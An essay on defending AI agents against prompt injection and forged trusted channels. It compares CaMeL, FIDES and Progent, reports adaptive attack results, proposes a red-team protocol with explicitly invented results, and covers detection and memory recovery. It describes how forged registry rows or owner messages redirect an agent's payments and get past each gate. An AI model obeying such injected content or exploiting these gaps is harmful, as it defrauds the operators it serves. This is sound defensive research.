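CaMeL, FIDES and Progent are three well-known gates. They differ in what they still restrict when a hostile message carries a trusted tag.

CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, makes the plan final before the agent reads any outside data. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one language model takes the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks those records and allows or denies the call. A forged registry row can change the account number, but it can't add a step to the plan, such as emailing the supplier list to a stranger.

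The policy won't stop the redirected payment, because the row has a trusted tag. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models CaMeL's design mathematically and proves that changes to untrusted data can't influence any value that tests as trusted. The theorem covers only data labelled untrusted. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL's interpreter can break the theorem's guarantee by leaving a value labelled trusted even though it depends on an untrusted condition, so an attacker may sometimes influence a trusted value without forging anything.

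FIDES, the system from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, lets the model plan as it goes. Under its strictest rule, a consequential tool call runs only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted. To keep the planning model's context trusted, FIDES replaces untrusted text with a variable name. A second model without tools can read the stored text and return a restricted answer. If that answer can only be yes or no, hostile text can influence only one bit.

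FIDES hides text only if its label is less trusted than the conversation's, so under the published algorithm a forged registry row would reach the planning model in full. If the attacker also wrote instructions in the row's comment field, the model might follow them, and the gate would treat the resulting actions as trusted. A forged tool reply could therefore do more damage in FIDES than in CaMeL.

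Both systems also check who may read the data that a tool sends out. This check can still stop the agent from following an instruction in a forged row to send confidential files to an outsider. It doesn't help with account B, where the attacker wants money, not information.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits tool calls with rules about tool names and arguments, whatever their source. A language model drafts the rules for each task from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, then determines whether a change would permit any new call. Such a change needs approval, while one that only narrows the rules takes effect automatically.

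In the paper's example, the agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", and the rules narrow so that it can message only alice. The same step could help a forger. After the purchasing agent reads the forged row, its rules could narrow from "pay this supplier" to "pay account B". Nobody would have to approve that change, and Progent would then block a payment to account A.

Progent also lets the operator write fixed rules by hand that apply to every task, even if someone forges the owner's message. But in the published algorithm, the task's own rules decide any call that no fixed rule matches, so a fixed rule that allows payments to account A doesn't forbid payments to account B. To block those, the operator has to write an explicit prohibition.

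| Gate | Forged registry row | Forged message from the owner |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Can redirect the payment but not add steps | The attacker's request becomes the plan |
| FIDES | Can redirect the payment and perhaps add actions | The attacker's request directs the planning model |
| Progent's task rules | Can redirect the payment, and the rules may narrow to account B | The model writes the rules to suit the attacker's request |
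| Progent's fixed rules | Still apply | Still apply |

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies trust in the initial prompt, the problem in the right-hand column, as one of three core gaps in CaMeL's security.

### Caps, fixed recipients and delays

A limit is independent of provenance only if an attacker can't change it through one of the agent's channels. The purchasing agent could have these:

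| Limit | Does it hold if someone forges the registry? | How an attacker could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| At most $5,000 per payment | Yes | Split a large theft into small payments |
| At most $10,000 a day in total to new accounts | Yes | Continue for several days |
| Payments only to listed accounts | Only if the list is stored outside the registry | Get the account onto the list |
| Two-day delay before money goes to a new account | Yes, if the payment system decides which accounts are new | Hope that nobody looks during the delay |

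If the owner can lift a limit by chat message, anyone who takes over the owner's session can lift it too. Changes to limits should require a separate login that the agent can't use.

Progent's rules check the arguments of one call at a time, so they can cap each payment but not the day's total. A thief could take $100,000 in twenty payments of $5,000. The gate also needs a counter that tracks the daily total. The FIDES paper says its loop could easily be extended to check the sequence of past actions.

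The daily cap and the delay work together. Suppose an attacker orders the maximum amount C every day, the system holds each payment for D days, and someone discovers the fraud after T days and cancels everything still waiting. The loss is then at most

C × (T − D), or nothing if T is no longer than D.

If C is $10,000, the delay is two days and discovery comes after five days, the thief gets at most $30,000. Discovery within two days prevents any loss. These limits also delay legitimate payments. A $100,000 invoice from a supplier that has changed banks would be ten times the daily cap, so the owner would have to pay it by hand.

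### False text that a person believes

None of these gates covers a false statement that leads a person to act. Suppose the agent reads the forged row and tells the owner that the supplier has moved to account B, and the owner then pays through the bank's website. The agent hasn't called a payment tool, so the gate, caps and delay don't apply.

Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL explicitly excludes attacks whose payload is text, such as a poisoned document that produces a misleading summary. Progent also excludes attacks on text output. FIDES treats answers to the user as inconsequential in its main policies, and its test discounted some apparent attack successes because the attack had changed only text.

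An operator can reduce this risk by having the program, not the model, display the source and date beside every account number. The owner would then see that account B came from a registry row created yesterday, but not that the row is false, so the bank should apply its own limits to payments that people make directly.

### Adaptive tests of Progent and CaMeL

Progent's designers reported that it cut attack success on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues retested it with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Their injections presented the hostile action as routine and already authorised, to try to get Progent's rule-writing model to permit it.

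| Measure | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office tasks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Mean share of user tasks completed | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent clearly helped in this test, but the adaptive result is weak evidence. Narisetty and colleagues used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and to write the rules. They tried a single attack template on eight user tasks in each of three areas, and ran the test three times. The adaptive attack did worse than the ordinary one, so the low figure may reflect a poor attack as much as a strong defence. They suggest that the milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds agent security tools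 based on this kind of gate, but they describe these limits openly.

The defence reduced the share of office tasks completed from 56.3% to 28.5%, although no attack on those tasks had succeeded even without it. Defended runs also needed about 15 times as many calls to the language model per task.

In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model generated an injection, received its success rate, and tried again for up to six rounds. On GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and 7.7% with Progent. CaMeL gave the best protection overall but reduced ordinary usefulness the most on four of the five models. Vague requests were riskier. Without a defence, the standard attack worked 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more specific kinds of request.

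Progent did much worse in an Amazon test from November 2026. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) wrote attacks that tamper with the task in progress instead of starting a new one. In one case, an agent settles a dispute over a damaged item, and the buyer's evidence cites a false policy to raise the refund from $899.99 to $1,074.99. Across five models, such attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time without a defence and 15.4% with Progent. In runs with two of the models, Progent blocked only eight of the 116 tampered calls.

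The difference arises because many AgentDojo attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't, so a rule about tools stops them, while the refund attack uses a tool that the task requires and changes only a value. Redirecting a payment to account B also changes only a value, so the Amazon result is the better guide for the purchasing agent. CaMeL held these attacks to a 1.3% success rate, but the agent completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks, down from 95.3% without a defence.

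*INFUSE* (2026) found that neither a CaMeL-style control nor Progent clearly reduced attack success across five models. It tested its own adaptations of both for command-line agents, so the result may not apply to the original designs. Together, these tests suggest that a gate's score depends heavily on whether its rules cover the value the attacker wants to change.

### Why published tests miss forged channels

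Most of these tests don't allow the attacker to forge a channel. The attacker in Louck's test can't forge an item's origin. In the Amazon test, a buyer can write false evidence but can't alter the platform's order record. Ma and colleagues treat the user and the agent's software as trusted.

FIDES labeled its test data in a way that excluded forgery. AgentDojo doesn't supply trust labels, so FIDES marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. Every attack therefore arrived with an untrusted label. This gave a clear baseline for testing the gate, but the result of zero successful attacks can't show what happens when a label is wrong.

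Progent's threat model is broader, because an attacker may control any tool's reply. But Shi and colleagues removed two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls the information source doesn't need prompt injection and can instead change the information, a change that even a human could not detect. This is a reasonable limit for a study of prompt injection, but it excludes the forged registry row.

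Narisetty and colleagues include forged provenance in their proposed protocol for adaptive tests, but their own experiment couldn't cover it because Progent doesn't use provenance tags. Singh's flood test, in which false messages had the same rating as true ones, is one of the few exceptions. An operator who wants to know how a particular agent handles forgery will probably have to test it.

### Give the tester one trusted channel at a time

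The test should start from the assumption that the attacker has already got in.

1. Copy the whole system, including its connectors, limits and alerts. Use invented suppliers and a payment tool that records orders without sending money.
2. Run ordinary tasks with no attack. Include some true changes of account, so that a defence can't score well by rejecting every change.
3. Give the tester genuine access to one channel, such as the token for the registry's nightly import. The tester should send messages through the real connector and not edit tags by hand, because the connector is part of the test.
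4. Explain the defence to the tester and set a budget, such as 50 messages over two weeks. Allow false values, hidden instructions and periods of good behaviour.
5. Don't tell the people who watch the alerts when the attack will begin.
6. Restore the system and repeat with the next channel. Then try pairs of channels that the two-source rule treats as independent.

The tester should record four results for each channel. The first is the number of false beliefs, which the tester counts by asking the agent in a new session which account is correct. The second is the number of payments the agent orders, counted separately because the gate may stop an agent that believes the false account. The third is usefulness, measured as the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes. The fourth is time to detection, measured from the first forged message until someone recognises the attack.

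These invented results are for the purchasing agent with its original gate, which doesn't require a second source.

| Channel given to the tester | False beliefs | Payments ordered to account B | Ordinary tasks completed | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 94% | not applicable |
| Supplier's mailbox | 9 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 93% | 3 hours |
| Registry import token | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 94% | 6 days |
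| Owner's chat session | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 94% | not within 14 days |

The gate stopped every payment based on the forged emails, but the agent still treated nine of them as true and might repeat the false account to the owner. When the tester used the token, the attack went unnoticed for six days. With a two-day delay and a cap of $10,000 a day, the owner could lose up to four days of payments, or $40,000, in that time. The operator could require a second source, lengthen the delay or find a faster way to detect forged rows. The agent did its ordinary tasks as usual during the attacks, so nobody would have noticed a problem from its performance.

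If the model's choices affect the outcome, zero successes in 30 trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 10%. If fixed code alone determines the outcome, one trial of each case may be enough.

### Signs of a forged channel

A mismatch between the claimed sender and the authenticated one is the clearest warning. Louck calls this label drift and suggests that the monitor flag it. The flag would catch a chat user who copies the owner's display name, but not someone with a stolen token. To detect a stolen token, the operator has to look for other changes, such as an unfamiliar device, an unusual time of day or different client software.

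Bhardwaj lists two signs of a hostile writer in a shared memory: an abnormal volume of writes, and content that contradicts established facts. Suppose the registry normally receives three account changes a month, or about 0.1 a day. If changes were independent, five or more would arrive on the same day about once in 13 million days. Real changes sometimes come in batches, for instance after a bank merger, but five in a day would still justify a phone call. A single change arrives on nearly one day in ten, so monitoring the rate would not catch a thief who forges one row.

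A contradiction with the old record is a better sign of a single forged row, but honest changes contradict it too. Broad alarms also produce too many false warnings. If one registry update in 10,000 is forged and an alarm flags 1% of the honest ones, staff must check about 100 harmless updates for each forgery. An alert limited to the few updates that change an account number is better. It should arrive before the payment delay ends and go to someone who can contact the supplier independently.

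The log also has to survive the attack. In Louck's design, each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so editing an entry later breaks the chain. An attacker who controls the whole log could recompute the chain, so the operator should regularly copy the latest hash to a separate system. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on recording what agents do and found little reporting of tamper-evident records.

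### Remove the forged messages from a belief

Before correcting any data, the operator should revoke the stolen token, end its open sessions and hold all pending payments. Otherwise the attacker can put the false row back. The operator should then find everything the attacker wrote. SuperLocalMemory, Bhardwaj's system, records who wrote each memory, the route it came by, the writer's trust score at the time and any later changes, so an investigator can isolate everything from one writer. But if the registry connector uses the same identity for clerks and the nightly import, that search will also return legitimate rows.

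A belief that ordinary code has calculated is the easiest thing to repair. In the earlier example, four genuine messages rated 0.9 moved the odds of account A from even to 6,561 to 1. Suppose five forged messages with the same rating then name B. Each divides those odds by 9:

6,561 / 9⁵ = 6,561 / 59,049 = 1/9.

The memory now considers B nine times as likely as A. If the log identifies the five forged messages and their ratings, the operator can divide out their factors, which means multiplying the odds of A by 9 five times:

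(1/9) × 59,049 = 6,561.

The odds are back at 6,561 to 1 for account A. The order of the messages doesn't matter because multiplication gives the same result in any order.

The investigator has to know which messages to remove. If the investigator misses one of the five forgeries, the odds are 729 to 1, which still favours the right account. But if all nine messages came through the same channel and nobody can tell which are forged, the operator has to remove them all. The odds then return to 1 to 1, and the agent needs new evidence.

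Division also requires that the memory only multiplied. Suppose it keeps every probability between 0.01 and 0.99. The four genuine messages then raise the odds to only 99 to 1, and the five forged ones lower them to 1 to 99. Dividing out the forgeries gives about 596 to 1, instead of the 99 to 1 that the genuine messages alone would have given. A memory that allows for the chance that a whole channel is forged has a similar problem, because its messages don't have separate factors to divide out. It is safer to start from the original odds and use the same program to replay only the messages that the operator still trusts.

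### What the log can't undo

Removing forged messages doesn't undo what the agent has already done with them. Suppose it wrote a note saying "The supplier now uses account B." The forged message's influence can't be separated from the rest of the note, and a later session may treat the note as new evidence. The operator has to find and delete every note that drew on a forged message, then have the agent write replacements from the remaining sources. If a note also contained honest information, its replacement may omit some of it.

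The operator can find these notes only if the log records what influenced each one. Wang and colleagues distinguish influence from support because a false memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. A log that keeps only the evidence cited for each conclusion could omit an instruction that led the agent to ignore a genuine email. If the agent never saved that email, there is no false note to delete, and the operator has to retrieve the email from the mailbox and process it again.

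Other stored decisions also need correcting, because restoring account A in the registry doesn't change them. Progent's rules may have narrowed to allow only account B, or the gate may have saved B as a confirmed account. SuperLocalMemory may have lowered its trust scores for honest clerks because they contradicted the forged row. Wang and colleagues list recovery as an open challenge, so an operator should practise the repair on the test copy and then check the agent's answers in a new session.

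Correcting the agent's memory does not reverse a completed payment. The company can ask its bank to recall the money, but the thief may already have moved it. Changing the registry back to account A protects the next invoice, but the company still owes the supplier for this one.
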